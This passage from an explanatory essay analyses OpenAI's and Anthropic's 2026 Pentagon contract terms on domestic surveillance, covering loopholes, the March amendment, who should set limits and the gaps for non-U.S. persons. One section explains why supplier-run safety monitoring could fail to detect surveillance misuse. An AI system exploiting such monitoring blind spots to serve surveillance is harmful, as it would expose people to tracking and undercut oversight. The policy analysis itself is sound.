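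The government's lawyers had offered an argument that suits this more deferential approach. According to Huamani's Associated Press report *Judge* (2026), they told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them like physical equipment. That description is fair, but it applies equally to OpenAI's models, so it can't by itself explain why only Anthropic received the label. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

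Both rulings can be in effect at once because they cover different measures. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Most of the agencies that followed Trump's order cannot act on it. As of November 2026, the Washington case was still open and neither court had ruled on surveillance.

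### OpenAI's first wording

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government moved against Anthropic. OpenAI published the main clauses the next day and announced an addition on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes those clauses and the addition, but not the whole contract.

The first version opens by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Three clauses then deal with surveillance.

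- **Private information:** when the Pentagon handles it for intelligence work, it must follow the Fourth Amendment, FISA, other named authorities, and military directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.
- **Monitoring:** the Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".
- **Policing:** it may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit.

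The clause on monitoring protects U.S. persons only from "unconstrained" monitoring, so monitoring under some set of rules seems to be allowed. It also covers only "private information", wording that did not stop the Pentagon from using data it had bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its closing phrase refers back to the existing authorities. The clause therefore adds little to what the law already forbids.

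Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of phone location data and has the model list the regular visitors to a mosque in Michigan, many of them citizens. The first wording appears to allow this as long as the agency has a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It would forbid the agency from having the model read through Americans' private emails with no legal limits and no such purpose.

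### What the amendment changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sentences added in March left the original wording in place and went further in several ways.

| | First wording | Added wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | "U.S. persons" | "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| What is forbidden | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including "deliberate tracking" |
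| Purchased data | Not mentioned | Expressly included |
| Link to existing law | "As consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |

Adding "nationals" makes little difference because nearly all US nationals are already citizens. The main exception is people born in American Samoa. The clause on purchased data matters much more. It forbids deliberate tracking of US persons "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which would cover the list of mosque visitors if the purpose were to track the Americans on it. The clause may also limit what a buyer can do with records that carry only an advertising number, since the purpose of matching them to addresses is to identify people.

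The word "intentionally" leaves a gap much like the one in Section 702. Suppose a military command asks the model to summarise an arms dealer's messages in Yemen, and some of them come from his cousin in Chicago. The amended wording appears to allow the summary because the command is watching the dealer, even though the summary describes an American's private life. If an officer then asks the model for everything it can find on the cousin, the surveillance becomes deliberate and the clause should forbid it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the harder case of large datasets that happen to include Americans' records. A model that scans millions of people for signs of foreign spying examines all the Americans among them, but the Pentagon could say it was not trying to monitor any of them.

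The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the law requires the ban, or that the ban goes only as far as the law does. EFF warns that the government has long interpreted the law loosely enough to permit mass surveillance, and has fought to keep courts from reviewing it. Even under the second reading, the sentence that names purchased data helps, because it states what the Pentagon understands the ban to forbid.

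The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This may protect Americans more than any of the definitions, because the NSA collects the messages under Section 702. But the two sentences OpenAI published do not include this affirmation, and the company's shifting statements raised new doubts about how willing it was to do what the government asked, according to The Intercept (2026).

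### Whether OpenAI can enforce its limits

OpenAI argues that its contract is stronger than Anthropic's was because it does not rely on promises alone. The Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety software there, and staff with security clearances help oversee the work. That is an advantage over a supplier that cannot see prompts. But a file of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to soldiers abroad or commuters in Detroit, so to detect domestic surveillance the software would need information about where the file came from and whose phones were in it.

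The company also says that its contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so the Pentagon could not widen its rights by changing the law. The published text supports this for autonomous weapons, where it cites a directive with its date. The surveillance clauses list statutes, an executive order and "applicable" directives without specifying which version applies.

If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. An American the Pentagon had tracked would probably never find out, and the published clauses give them no right to complain.

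### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that voters choose a government, the government makes and follows the law, and a supplier should not add its own rules. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because a company's leaders answer to no voters and their next policy may be worse than the present one.

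Parnell and Amodei could both be right about the law if they meant different things by mass surveillance. Parnell's statement fits tapping Americans' phones without a warrant, while Amodei's example was buying their records. But if the Pentagon wanted to do neither, it had little to lose by accepting an explicit ban. Its best answer is that the supplier should not be the one to decide what counts as mass surveillance in doubtful cases. That also helps explain why it could accept OpenAI's amendment within days. Anthropic presented its exception as a limit beyond the law, whereas OpenAI's clause begins by tying itself to the law, so the Pentagon could regard that clause as a statement of rules it already followed.

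Anthropic's argument is strongest on timing. FISA dates from 1978, and *Carpenter* left purchased data unresolved, while AI has made it easy to analyse such data on everyone. If the law takes ten years to address this, an agency could build files on most of the population before then. But a company's refusal delays this only if other suppliers also refuse. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

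EFF agrees with Anthropic about the danger, but argues that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on "closed-door contract negotiations" between the military and a company, and that Congress has neglected its duty to write the safeguards. A statute would bind every agency and supplier and be enforceable in court, while a Pentagon contract does not cover the FBI or the immigration agencies. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point after the amendment, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. He thought the new language answered the questions about the original wording, but that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

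The Senate let the bill on purchased data die, and members of Congress argued over Section 702 for months while the public could not read the court's latest findings about it. This record strengthens the case for contract limits as a stopgap until Congress acts, but it does not make them a substitute for law.

### People who are not U.S. persons

All these proposals mainly protect Americans, but many of the people US agencies watch are not American. The rules also set different limits.

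| Person | Can an agency target them under Section 702? | Does OpenAI's added wording protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen in Chicago | No | Yes |
| A permanent resident visiting Turkey | No | Probably, though "domestic" is unclear |
| A foreign student in Boston | No, while in the country | No |
| The student's mother in Lahore | Yes, for foreign intelligence | No |

Section 702 protects anyone known to be in the United States, but the contract's clause covers only U.S. persons and nationals. The clause would not protect the foreign students whose visas the State Department revoked over their views on Gaza, unless they were also permanent residents. It would not stop a Pentagon unit from tracking them with purchased data, though the unit would still have to obey other laws.

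Anthropic's exception has a similar limit. Its ordinary terms ban surveillance of people without their consent, but its Pentagon terms allowed some intelligence collection, and Amodei has said he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. TechRadar also quotes Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that the "biggest losers" were everyday people and civilians in conflict zones, because layers of opacity make it hard to understand what military AI does in war.

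Governments have reasons to treat their own residents differently. They can arrest and prosecute people at home, which makes domestic surveillance especially dangerous to democracy, and they need to learn what hostile states and armed groups are planning. These reasons make a stronger case for extra protection at home than for having no limit abroad. An army can kill a person abroad based on an intelligence file. Neither company's surveillance clause would have protected most of the owners of the 55 million Pakistani phones that SKYNET searched.
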